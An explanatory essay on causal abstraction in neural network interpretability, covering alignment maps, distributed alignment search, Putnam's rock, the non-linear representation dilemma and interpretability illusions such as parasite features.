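Redwood Research uses replacement activations from other inputs rather than zeros, because zeros could disrupt later layers for unrelated reasons, as in Davies's nutrient example.

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing tests a weaker claim than the hypothesis. It tests whether the network treats two inputs as interchangeable wherever the algorithm does. In the same-or-different network, scrubbing could replace (H₁, H₂) = (1, 0) with (0, 1), since both come from pairs that differ, and the output would stay the same. It would never turn a differing pair into a matching one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing doesn't intervene on the algorithm, so it can't establish which change in the network corresponds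 to which change in the algorithm. If the hypothesis is that every detail of every activation matters, scrubbing can't replace anything, so the hypothesis can't fail the test.

### Variables spread across many units

The hand-built network has separate units for each comparison, but trained networks seldom separate variables this way. Researchers in the 1980s already knew that a single unit usually helps represent several things, and that the representation of a single thing is usually spread over many units. Training rewards correct outputs, and later layers can use a weighted combination of many units as easily as a single unit, so training puts little pressure on the network to reserve a unit for each variable.

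Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with only two hidden units. Their network has to say whether both of its inputs are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is just the input rotated by 20°. The proposed algorithm stores the two inputs in separate variables, V₁ and V₂, and then checks that both are 1.

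With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping V₁ in the algorithm gives two 1s, so its answer becomes "true". If we match V₁ to h₁, the network gets h₁ = 0.60 from the source and keeps h₂ = 0.94 from the base. These add up to 1.54, so the network's answer is still "false", and the algorithm seems to be the wrong description of the network.

But suppose we rotate the hidden layer back before swapping, using the coordinates

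z₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, z₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂.

Apart from rounding, these equal x₁ and x₂. Swapping z₁ gives (1, 1), which is h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28 in the original units. The sum is 1.88, and the network now outputs "true". Both variables were in the network from the start, but neither had its own unit.

The rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function R that re-describes activations h as new coordinates z = R(h) without losing information. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general layout of z, which has one block of coordinates for each variable of the algorithm and another for activity that doesn't affect the behavior.

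Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues require that changes made through such a map act like ordinary interventions, and illustrate this with the digits of a number. Changing the tens digit of 91 to 8 gives 81. Changes to the tens and units digits give the same result in either order, and a second change to the tens digit overrides the first. The digits therefore behave like separate variables even though the system stores a single number. Flipping a value between 0 and 1 doesn't count as an ordinary intervention, because doing it twice restores the original value.

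With this addition, Geiger, Harding and Icard define a network N as implementing an algorithm M if some alignment map from an allowed class turns N into a model of which M is a constructive abstraction.

### Learning the rotation

A researcher can find the rotation by inspection when a layer has two units, but needs a search when it has hundreds. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to perform this search. The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, then prepares many examples. Each example consists of a base, one or more sources, the variables to swap, and the algorithm's answer after the swap.

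The search starts with some rotation R. It runs the network on the base and the source up to the chosen layer, rotates both sets of activations, and copies the coordinates assigned to the variable from the source to the base. It then rotates the result back with R⁻¹, runs the rest of the network, and compares the output with the algorithm's. Gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, makes small changes to R to reduce the disagreement, while the network's weights stay fixed. After many rounds, the researcher measures the IIA.

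Researchers originally chose the number of coordinates by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version called Boundless DAS, which learns this number by giving each coordinate an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. Researchers still have to propose the algorithm before looking for it in the network, a strategy Méloux and colleagues call "what-then-where". This strategy can't reveal an algorithm that nobody thought to try.

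Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a network that had learned the same-or-different task and made no errors. In the first layer, which has 16 units, the algorithm with both comparisons reached an IIA of 0.88 with one coordinate per variable, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. Searching through groups of whole units instead gave at most 0.60. In the third layer, IIA was about 0.50, which is chance. IIA also stayed near chance for an algorithm that remembers only the first object, even though that algorithm would solve the task perfectly.

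This is good evidence that rotation matters, but the scores come from the same data used to fit the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. Swaps that were not used in the fitting would make a fairer test. The researchers also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which answered correctly only half the time. DAS could not raise the IIA of small random networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. They took this as a sign that DAS can't construct new behavior out of random structure. The rise in IIA suggests a more cautious conclusion, because a search over a large enough hidden layer may create the effect it is meant to detect.

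A second experiment shows that even a perfect score can mislead about what a variable holds. The researchers used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence makes another true. For example, if someone is in a taxi, that person is in a car, because "taxi" entails "car". Negation reverses the answer. The proposed algorithm had one variable for the relation between the two words and one for the negation, and DAS matched both in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers with an IIA of 1.00.

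They then used a second rotation to split the coordinates assigned to the relation into one part for each word. This worked almost perfectly, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the layer apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The original test could not distinguish these cases because swapping both words also swaps their relation. In the same-or-different network, a similar attempt to extract the first object from the first comparison scored only about 0.51, which suggests that this network did store the result of the comparison.

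### A circuit that never compares the second pair

Geiger, Harding and Icard test their definition with another circuit, M*, which has the same four inputs as the original algorithm and always gives the same answer. Its first internal variable, D₁, is 1 if the first pair matches. Its second, D₂, depends on all four inputs and equals the final answer, which C copies. M* has no variable for the second pair, and no later variable depends on D₁.

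Yet an alignment map can turn M* into the original algorithm. Let B₁ = D₁, and let B₂ be 1 when D₁ = D₂ and 0 when they differ. For the base (1,1,0,1), D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, which are the correct values. For the source (1,0,1,1), D₁ is 0, so B₁ = 0. Swapping this value into the base gives B₁ = 0 and leaves B₂ = 0. In the circuit's own variables, D₁ is now 0, and D₂ must be 1 because B₂ = 0 requires them to differ. C copies D₂, so the answer changes from 0 to 1, matching the algorithm's output. All the other swaps work too.

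If this map is allowed, M* implements the algorithm. But the map itself performs the algorithm's last step, because translating back sets D₂ to 1 when B₁ = B₂ and to 0 otherwise. M* only copies the result. In the ReLU network, by contrast, we copied two numbers, and the network's later layers computed the new answer. A plain intervention also distinguishes M* from the algorithm, because changing B₁ always changes the algorithm's answer, whereas changing D₁ alone never changes the answer of M*.

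Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, would exclude M*. If we treat D₁ and D₂ as ordinary numbers, with C = 1 whenever D₂ is above some cut-off, then a swap through a linear map makes D₂ the sum of a contribution from the source and a contribution from the base. This sum would have to be above the cut-off when the two comparisons agree and below it when they disagree, which is impossible because the two sums for agreement add up to the same total as the two sums for disagreement.

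Geiger, Harding and Icard are nevertheless inclined to accept that M* implements the algorithm, since the map lets us fully control the circuit in the algorithm's terms. They attribute our reluctance to agree to a sense that the claim explains little. If a child solved the puzzle the way M* does, we might not want to say that the child noticed that two faces had the same expression. We would also have little reason to expect the child to succeed if the faces were replaced with arrows.

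This seems too generous. The rule for D₂ might be a table of sixteen answers, or it might contain two comparisons and a step that combines them. Parts of the circuit carry out the algorithm's steps only in the second case, and a more detailed causal model would show this. With the map above, the definition does not distinguish the two cases. What it means to implement an algorithm therefore depends heavily on which maps are allowed. According to a 2025 theorem, if any map is allowed, almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

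## Why an unrestricted mapping proves nothing

This theorem has a predecessor in the philosophy of mind. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam set out a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for which state comes next. Putnam wanted to discredit the theory that to have a mind is to implement the right program. If his proof works, a rock implements that program too. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* points out that a human brain would then implement infinitely many programs and ought to have a mind for each.

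### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam's proof assumes that an object's total physical state never repeats, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. Under its definition, an object implements an automaton over some period if we can match the object's physical states to the automaton's states so that both go through the same sequence. The proof also assumes that any collection of physical states, however dissimilar, may count as one state.

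We can map an automaton that alternates between A and B onto a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. We call the rock's states during the first minute s₁, during the second s₂, and so on up to s₇. None of these overlap, because the rock never returns to an earlier state. If we define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. We could match it to any other automaton by grouping the rock's states differently. The essay *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* observes that a list of whole numbers would work as well as a rock, with the number N standing for step N of the program.

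Putnam made a weaker claim about automata that receive inputs and produce outputs, since a rock doesn't produce the required outputs. He argued that a system implements every automaton whose outputs match its own for the same inputs. If so, once we know which function a system computes, there is nothing more to find out about its algorithm.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claimed that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His main objection was that 0s and 1s, unlike mass, are not physical features of anything, so someone always has to assign them.

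### Reliable steps and separate parts

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that Putnam's rock reproduces only a trace, the sequence of states that an automaton goes through on one occasion. If the automaton's rule also includes a step from C to D, an implementation needs a physical state for C that would lead to one for D, even if the machine never enters C. The rock's steps from A to B also depended on the exact conditions around it during those seven minutes, and a passing truck might have shaken it into a state that belonged to neither group. Chalmers therefore requires that whenever the object is in a state that counts as A, however it got there, it goes into one that counts as B.

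Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies with the weaker claim that every open system at least implements an automaton's trace over a limited time. That would be little help to someone studying a network, who wants to know what the network will do with other inputs.

Chalmers then shows that reliability isn't enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the steps reliable, and each setting of the dial gives another series of states, which we can match to the parts of the automaton that the first series never reached. The rock therefore meets the stricter definition for every automaton without inputs.

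For automata with inputs, the object also needs a memory that enters a different state for every sequence of inputs. Imagine a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If we add a dial and an input memory to the first machine, it implements the second, even though no part of it tests for primes. The memory's state identifies the sequence of inputs so far, so we can match it to whatever state the prime tester would be in after those inputs.

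Chalmers's solution is to describe states as having parts. For column addition, the parts might be the two digits in the current column, the carry and the digits already written. An implementation must have a separate physical region for each part, and it must take the right next step from every combination of their values. The input memory fails this test if each region only adds the latest input to its own record, because the carry's region then never depends on the digits' regions, whereas in column addition the new carry depends on the digits.

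One kind of false implementation is still possible, in which every region copies the contents of all the others at each step. Each region then always identifies the whole previous state, so we can again match it to whatever the algorithm requires. With three regions, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Chalmers was satisfied that no physical system could do this, but he thought a better definition would exclude it on principle.

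He also warned against relaxing the requirement of separate regions. If an arbitrary mapping of the whole system can determine each part's value, dividing the system into parts no longer adds anything, and the input memory problem returns.

### Five conditions

Causal abstraction has the strengths of Chalmers's account, since it covers what would happen under interventions and requires variables that one can change separately. But an alignment map re-describes a whole layer at once, so the variables no longer need their own regions. Trained networks spread variables over many units, which is a good reason to drop that requirement, but Chalmers warned about dropping it.

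Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove what follows. Take any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions. There is then an invertible map for each layer such that network and algorithm agree after every interchange intervention, including interventions on several variables at once. The conditions are:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and of digital images.
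- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

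None of these conditions concerns how the network solves the task. The second is the most demanding, but Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, meets it with probability 1 if its weights are random and rounding is ignored. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third can fail because a language model may be unable to produce certain words, though this seems to be rare.

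The hand-built same-or-different network loses information. Its first layer keeps only the differences within each pair, so it has the same activations for (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0). Suppose an algorithm instead stores the first object and compares it later. If we take (1,1,0,1) as the base input and replace its first object with the one from (0,0,0,0), the algorithm answers 1. If we use the one from (1,1,0,0), it answers 0. The network has to give the same answer in both cases, because the activations swapped in are the same. No map of that layer can change this, so we can still rule out an algorithm when the network discards information the algorithm needs.

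### How the map does the work

To illustrate the proof, suppose a network adds any two numbers from 0 to 99, and we want to show that one of its layers holds the carry from column addition. Suppose also that the layer has only two units, and that each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers produces different activations in it. We give each pair a label, such as 0.2764 for 27 + 64 and 0.2132 for 21 + 32. The map turns the activations into two coordinates, one for the carry and one for everything else, and sets both coordinates to the pair's label. So 27 + 64 becomes (0.2764, 0.2764) and 21 + 32 becomes (0.2132, 0.2132). We can read the carry from the first coordinate because it identifies both numbers being added.

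Now we swap the carry from 27 + 64 into 21 + 32. This gives (0.2764, 0.2132), a pair that no input produces. The map must turn this pair back into activations, and we can choose which ones. According to column addition, a carry of 1 changes the answer from 53 to 63, so we pick activations that make the later layers output 63, perhaps ones very close to those for 31 + 32. We never run out of unused activations, because the possible swaps can be listed, while the points close to a given point are too numerous to list. Once we have done this for every swap, the network implements column addition with an IIA of 1.

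Suppose we prefer an algorithm that stores the first number, then adds the second to it. We keep all the labels and turn the same pair, (0.2764, 0.2132), into activations for 27 + 32 = 59. The network now implements this algorithm instead, also with an IIA of 1, although the network itself hasn't changed.

In both cases we worked out the answer to every swap ourselves and wrote it into the map. That takes almost 100 million entries, one for each pair of different sums. We used only one fact about the later layers, which is that they can produce every answer. An attribution based on such a map is a projection, because all of the algorithm's structure comes from the map.

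The proof uses the tricks that Chalmers described. A layer that keeps all inputs distinct is an input memory, and writing the full label in every coordinate is the same as copying the contents of every region into every other. In Chalmers's example the copies soon become too large to fit in the universe, but in the proof they take up no space, because a real number has unlimited digits. Actual computers store numbers with limited precision. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, too few to label every sentence that a language model might read. The theorem therefore strictly applies only to idealized networks, and experiments are needed to determine whether anyone can find such maps for real ones.

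### Networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network, which can bend and fold the activations in complicated ways and then undo every change. They could make this network more powerful by adding layers or units.

They began with the same-or-different task and a network with three layers of 16 units. With rotations, they again found that the algorithm that makes both comparisons fitted the first layer well and the third layer badly. With the more powerful map, the IIA was close to 1 in all three layers. This removed the difference between layers that might have suggested that the network makes both comparisons early on and merges them by the third layer.

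They then tested networks with random weights, which had never learned the task. The most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The next experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released copies from various stages of training. The models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or second of the pair, and it answers with the other name. Of the four sizes tested, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters (weights) learned the task. Yet with a powerful map, the IIA was essentially perfect for untrained models of all four sizes. It was also high for the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters,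 which still couldn't do the task, though training had made them somewhat harder to align. Five versions of the largest model started from different random weights, and for one of them the search found no good alignment.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't predict these results. They are possible because IIA counts only the answers after a swap. A swap usually creates a combination that no input produces, and the map can send it to activations for the right answer even if the network gets every ordinary sentence wrong. Causal abstraction also requires the network and the algorithm to agree when nobody intervenes, so by definition an untrained model doesn't implement the algorithm, but IIA alone doesn't show this. The task is also fairly easy for the map because there are only two names to choose from.

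The search could not fit one algorithm for the same-or-different task, which stores only the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small. When they fitted the map to just 1,000 examples, IIA on those examples rose above 99%, but with 1,280,000 examples it stayed below 55%. Geiger, Harding and Icard take this kind of failure as a sign that the maps in the theorem are very hard to find in practice. That is true for this algorithm, but the search found maps for the other algorithms without much trouble, even in untrained networks.

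### Allowing only linear maps

The most common response is to allow only linear invertible maps, such as rotations. This blocks the proof and excludes the circuit M* because a linear swap only adds a part from the source to a part from the base, so we can't choose a separate result for each combination. A rotation of 16 units has only 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to store the answers to millions of swaps.

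A restriction on the mapping needs a better justification than that it gives the result we want. Critics of Putnam complained that a state like "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" is unnatural, but Chalmers declined to use this objection because nobody could say objectively which states are natural. For networks, we have at least a mechanical reason to prefer linear maps, since a unit's weighted sum can extract a linearly stored variable in one step. If extracting a variable takes a ten-layer map, the next layer can't do it in one step, and we have little reason to think the network uses the variable in that form.

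Linear maps also have some empirical support. Researchers have used linear methods to find many variables in language models, including the sentiment of a text and the grammatical role of a word. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most powerful maps scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. They also point out that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may be learning part of the task.

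The main difficulty with allowing only linear maps is that networks can store variables in other ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe an experiment by Róbert Csordás and colleagues, who trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of the activations encodes the symbol, and their size encodes its position. Suppose an A in first place contributes 1 in a certain direction, and an A in second place contributes 0.1 in the same direction. If A occupies both places, the total is 1.1. The two entries are like the digits of a single number, and no rotation can separate them because they lie on the same line. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate record of the two positions.

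Linear maps can capture some supposed examples of non-linear storage. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can assign two coordinates to that plane. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a large language model stores a causal variable in a way that linear maps can't capture, but most researchers have searched only with linear maps, which weakens this evidence.

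The restriction therefore assumes that networks store information in a particular way. If that assumption is wrong for a network, the test will reject algorithms that the network does carry out. If we relax the restriction, we have to set another limit somewhere in the continuous range of maps between a rotation and a table of answers. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who used probes had the same argument years earlier, about how powerful a probe could be before it simply learned the property itself, and they never settled it.

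Researchers can at least report scores for maps of different sizes and for an untrained copy of the network. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map worked throughout training, while maps with one or two layers worked only later. The size of the smallest map that works therefore depends on what the network has learned. Comparing the trained network with the untrained copy would show how much of the score the map can produce alone. Requiring the map to be linear is not sufficient by itself, because even a search through linear directions can create effects that play no part in the network's normal operation.

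### Testing the map on new inputs

Another response is to deny that a map counts just because it exists. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since whoever builds it has to know the correct answer to every swap beforehand. *Caio Petroncini's Shortform* makes a related point about Putnam's rock. In a computer processor, the rule that turns voltages into 0s and 1s is set before any program runs and is the same for every program, whereas whoever builds the mapping for the rock must already know what the computation does. We could therefore require researchers to fix the map first and then test it on inputs they didn't use to build it.

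Sutter and colleagues tried this with the names. In their main experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them were not. When they tested the largest Pythia model on names that were not used to fit the map, even a powerful map failed on the untrained version. On the trained version, a powerful map was still perfect, and a linear map did reasonably well. This suggests that the map for the untrained model depended on particular names, while the map for the trained model captured something that the model uses for names in general.

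The results for the small networks are less reassuring. Their "objects" are lists of four random numbers, so practically every object in the test was new, yet the untrained networks still had an IIA above 80%. This is probably because a map that is itself a neural network can learn to compare two lists of numbers, and then does the comparing for any objects. The circuit M* has no variable for the second pair, but the map that turns it into the original algorithm also follows a general rule, so it works for all sixteen inputs.

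Testing on new inputs can expose a map that has memorized its answers, but not one that carries out part of the algorithm. To find out whether the steps take place in the network or in the map, we also have to limit what the map can compute. Researchers have to decide how different the new inputs should be. New sentences weren't different enough in the Pythia experiment, and only a test with new names revealed this.

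### Borrowing constraints from linguistics

The 2025 position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking the constraints from linguistics, which developed independently of neural networks. It holds that not all algorithms and maps deserve equal consideration at the start. Linguists already have detailed theories of which variables matter in a language and how they affect one another, and researchers could require an alignment to be consistent with these theories.

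One of its examples is vowel harmony, a rule in some languages that the vowels of a word must match. In Turkish, the plural of *ev* (house) is *evler*, but the plural of *at* (horse) is *atlar*, because the *a* in *at* is a back vowel, pronounced with the tongue further back. If a language model has a variable for this feature, switching it while the model processes *at* should change the ending to *-ler*. The switch should also affect other endings that follow the rule and leave unrelated parts of the sentence alone. A researcher can write down these predictions before examining the network, and any of them could be false.

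This makes it harder to adjust the hypothesis afterwards, but it does not restrict the map enough. Vowel harmony is an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it. If a network gets all the endings right and meets the other conditions, some map will make it pass all of these tests. The theory specifies what should happen when the feature changes, but we still have to limit how a map may change it.

Linguistics also doesn't provide a neutral standard, because more than one theory can fit the same sentences, as Quine's example of the two grammars showed. Theories may also be revised in light of the models themselves. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*, intervened on language models as they processed sentences such as questions, in which a word like "what" appears far from its normal place, and they suggest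 that such results can advance linguistic theory. They may well be right, but a theory revised to fit a language model's internals can no longer serve as independent evidence about that model. For many other tasks, there is no established theory to borrow from.

### Cheap implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion and see no reason to change their definition. They hold that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much.

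They accept it, as they accept M*, because the map lets us control the network in the algorithm's terms. They compare the result to a 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People usually welcome the theorem, although it doesn't restrict the mapping between regulator and system either.

The appeal to control seems to give the theorem too much credit. In the addition example, we can make the network output 63 by "switching on the carry", but only because we first calculated 63 and looked for activations that produce it. We could get the same control over any device that can display every number. If we already know that the network adds correctly, we learn nothing more from being told that it implements column addition in this sense.

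Geiger, Harding and Icard would partly agree, because they think a good explanation must provide more than control. It must also help with inputs and circumstances that nobody has examined yet. They argue that if we cared only about one fixed list of inputs, it would be hard to ask for more than the mapping provides. But we see only a small sample of what a network does, and we want to know how it will behave on other inputs and, often, after further training. Most tasks, such as summarizing a text, also have no complete list of cases.

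A map that contains the answers cannot help us predict what the network will do with new sums. It has no entry for 127 + 64, for example, and both of the algorithms we projected onto the network are equally well supported. The map may also stop working if further training shifts the weights slightly, because we chose its entries to suit the exact behavior of the later layers. But if the later layers respond to a carry in the same way whichever sum it comes from, we can expect them to do so for sums we haven't tried. There is some evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict a model's answers to unfamiliar versions of a task.

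This puts the burden in the right place, but it gives researchers no rule for choosing mappings. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that the algorithm's variables should be "native to how the system works", but they don't define "native". They expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and networks and from one task to another. In practice, a researcher learns whether a mapping was good when its predictions succeed or fail, and an engineer may need to know sooner.

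This permissive definition of "implement" can also mislead readers. Most will take the word to support predictions about mistakes and new cases, but under this definition it supports none. A researcher who uses it should therefore state which maps were allowed and what the algorithm predicts that could not be predicted from the network's correct answers alone.

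## Interventions that create the effect they report

Swapping activations between runs through a linear map can still mislead, even though a linear map cannot store a table of answers. Copying part of one run's activations into another may send a signal along a path that the network doesn't ordinarily use. The output then changes as it would if the network implemented the algorithm, although the network normally reaches its answers in some other way.

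### A swap through an idle unit

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network that outputs its input unchanged. For an input x, its three hidden units have activations h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is y = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ = x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ also varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is 0 for every input.

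Suppose a search for the input picks the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. A direction is a weighted combination of units, and the position along this one depends on h₁ + h₂. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The swap raises h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each unit, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if this direction held the input. But h₁ supplied the difference between the two runs, and h₂ turned it into a change in the output. Copying both units in full from the source gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

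Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 when it had to work out which of two people received something. Earlier research had found that one block of units contributes almost nothing to this task. Distributed alignment search (DAS) still found a direction in that block that seemed to record the order of the names. Swapping activations along this direction removed 47% of GPT-2's preference for the right name over the wrong one, whereas copying all of the block's activations slightly strengthened the preference. The researchers found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

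Makelov and colleagues had better results in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its output. Swapping along one direction there changed 75% of the answers, and that direction closely matched the one that later parts of the model respond to. They therefore recommended searching in the residual stream, since a signal can't bypass it.

Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. Other researchers noticed that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues later showed that, across a range of middle layers, these edits are nearly equivalent to a swap through an idle direction. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

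### The dispute over null spaces

The null space of a layer's outgoing weights contains the changes in activations that those weights cancel out, such as any change to h₁ alone. To detect an illusion, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of a direction that lies in the null space and repeated the swap. This cut the effect in GPT-2's idle block from 47% to 13.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that using a null space does not by itself make an intervention unfaithful. Activations vary with the input in many ways, and that variation can extend into the null space. Even h₃, which does pass the number on, is partly in it: raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing the null-space part from the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues swapped 5 into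 1 along this remaining part, the output rose only to 1.8, so the genuine direction seemed to fail the test.

That calculation uses the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues stretch it back to full length before the swap, which makes the output 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5, so their test still can't distinguish the two candidates in this small network. The network has a single output, so only one direction affects that output, and removing the null space turns both candidates into that direction.

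Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The swap in the idle block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, so they thought the experiment had failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues considered a 47% shift in preference significant for one block, because several parts of a model often contribute to the same answer. In a further experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that pair. Wu and colleagues objected that this supports only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer".

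Wu and colleagues are right that the null space is the wrong thing to object to. The random weights and the failure of the full copy are harder to explain away. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in every block that lies between two communicating parts of a model. Two real signals that cancel each other exactly could explain the results in one block, but it would be strange if all of those blocks contained such signals.

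### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of the problem that doesn't depend on a null space. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. A steering direction is one along which pushing the activations changes the output predictably. A parasite feature is a variable that an alignment map creates by linking a discriminative direction to a steering direction, although the network itself doesn't link them.

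Their thought experiment starts with a model that has learned English grammar, so it writes "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". One of its layers has a direction for grammatical number. They then add a neuron whose activation is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model produces the same output as the original.

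Suppose the model uses a plural verb whenever its position along the number direction is above 0, and that both "the man" and "the woman" are at −0.4. With the gender neuron first, their activations are (−1, −0.4) and (1, −0.4). A researcher takes the activations for "the man" and replaces their component along the diagonal between the two axes with the one from "the woman". This raises the sum of the coordinates from −1.4 to 0.6, so each rises by 1, giving (0, 0.6). The model now writes "the man are". The gender neuron isn't connected to anything downstream, but the swap makes gender appear to control the verb.

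The extra neuron isn't necessary in real models, because they already have directions that separate subjects by gender. These directions may lie outside the null space and affect other outputs, such as the choice between "he" and "she". The number direction isn't dormant either, since the model uses it for every plural subject.

### When a linear map can link two directions

Sutter and colleagues give conditions under which an invertible linear map can always create such a variable. Let d be an activation's position along the discriminative direction and s its position along the steering direction. The theorem has three assumptions:

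- Steerability: there is a threshold T such that the network gives one output whenever s is above T and the other whenever s is below −T.
- Discrimination: there is a number D such that d is above D for every input with the property and below −D for every input without it.
- Sufficient separation: the two directions are not parallel, and G/W > (M + T)/(2D).

Here M is the largest size of s on ordinary inputs, G is the smallest distance between the size of s and the threshold T, and W is the largest difference in d between two inputs of the same class.

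The map makes each swap add k(d_source − d_base) to s, where the researcher chooses k. A swap between classes must move s from as far away as −M to beyond T, so 2Dk must exceed M + T. A swap within a class must not move s across a threshold, so Wk must be less than G. A suitable k exists exactly when the inequality holds. With D = 2, W = 0.5, T = 3, M = 1 and G = 2, any k between 1 and 4 works. If k is 2, a swap between classes moves s by at least 8, and a swap within a class moves it by at most 1.

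None of this requires the network to use d when it sets s. Rotations offer only limited protection. They can't amplify the difference in d, but Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for them under stricter conditions, including that D exceeds M + T.

The theorem needs one more assumption, which they don't state. Swapping a sentence with itself changes nothing, so the model still writes "is" after "the woman", where the absurd gender rule requires "are". Causal abstraction also requires the model and the rule to agree without an intervention, so an English model doesn't implement the rule, even though the swaps between classes work. The theorem is more worrying for tasks that a network already gets right, such as addition.

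### Gender and verbs, carries and sums

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated a whole layer and then applied a further linear map to two of the resulting coordinates. Each swap copied one of these two coordinates.

They first trained such a map on the billion-parameter version of Pythia to make masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, although all the subjects were singular. In many layers of the model, copying the variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made plural verbs more likely on 50 new pairs of sentences. Results were similar in Qwen2-1.5b, a model from another family. In GPT-2 medium, rotations did as well as the more flexible maps, which may mean that rotations can find parasite features too.

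The idea that gender controls verbs is implausible, so this result is unlikely to mislead anyone. A carry in addition is a much more plausible hypothesis. A search for one in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right, had been suggested in a published benchmark for interpretability methods. Searches using rotations had failed, but the more flexible map succeeded at layer 20. When Sutter and colleagues copied the variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64, the answer dropped from 91 to 81, as it would in column addition without the carry.

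To test whether the variable was genuine, they plotted the two coordinates of the map as a plane. For each point in the plane, they took a random test input, moved its activations to that point and recorded how the output changed. In the plot for the carry, ordinary sums formed two clusters along one diagonal, one for sums with a carry and one for sums without. Both clusters were in a central region where the answer didn't change. The regions where the answer went up or down by ten were on either side, along the other diagonal. The plot for gender and verbs looked much the same.

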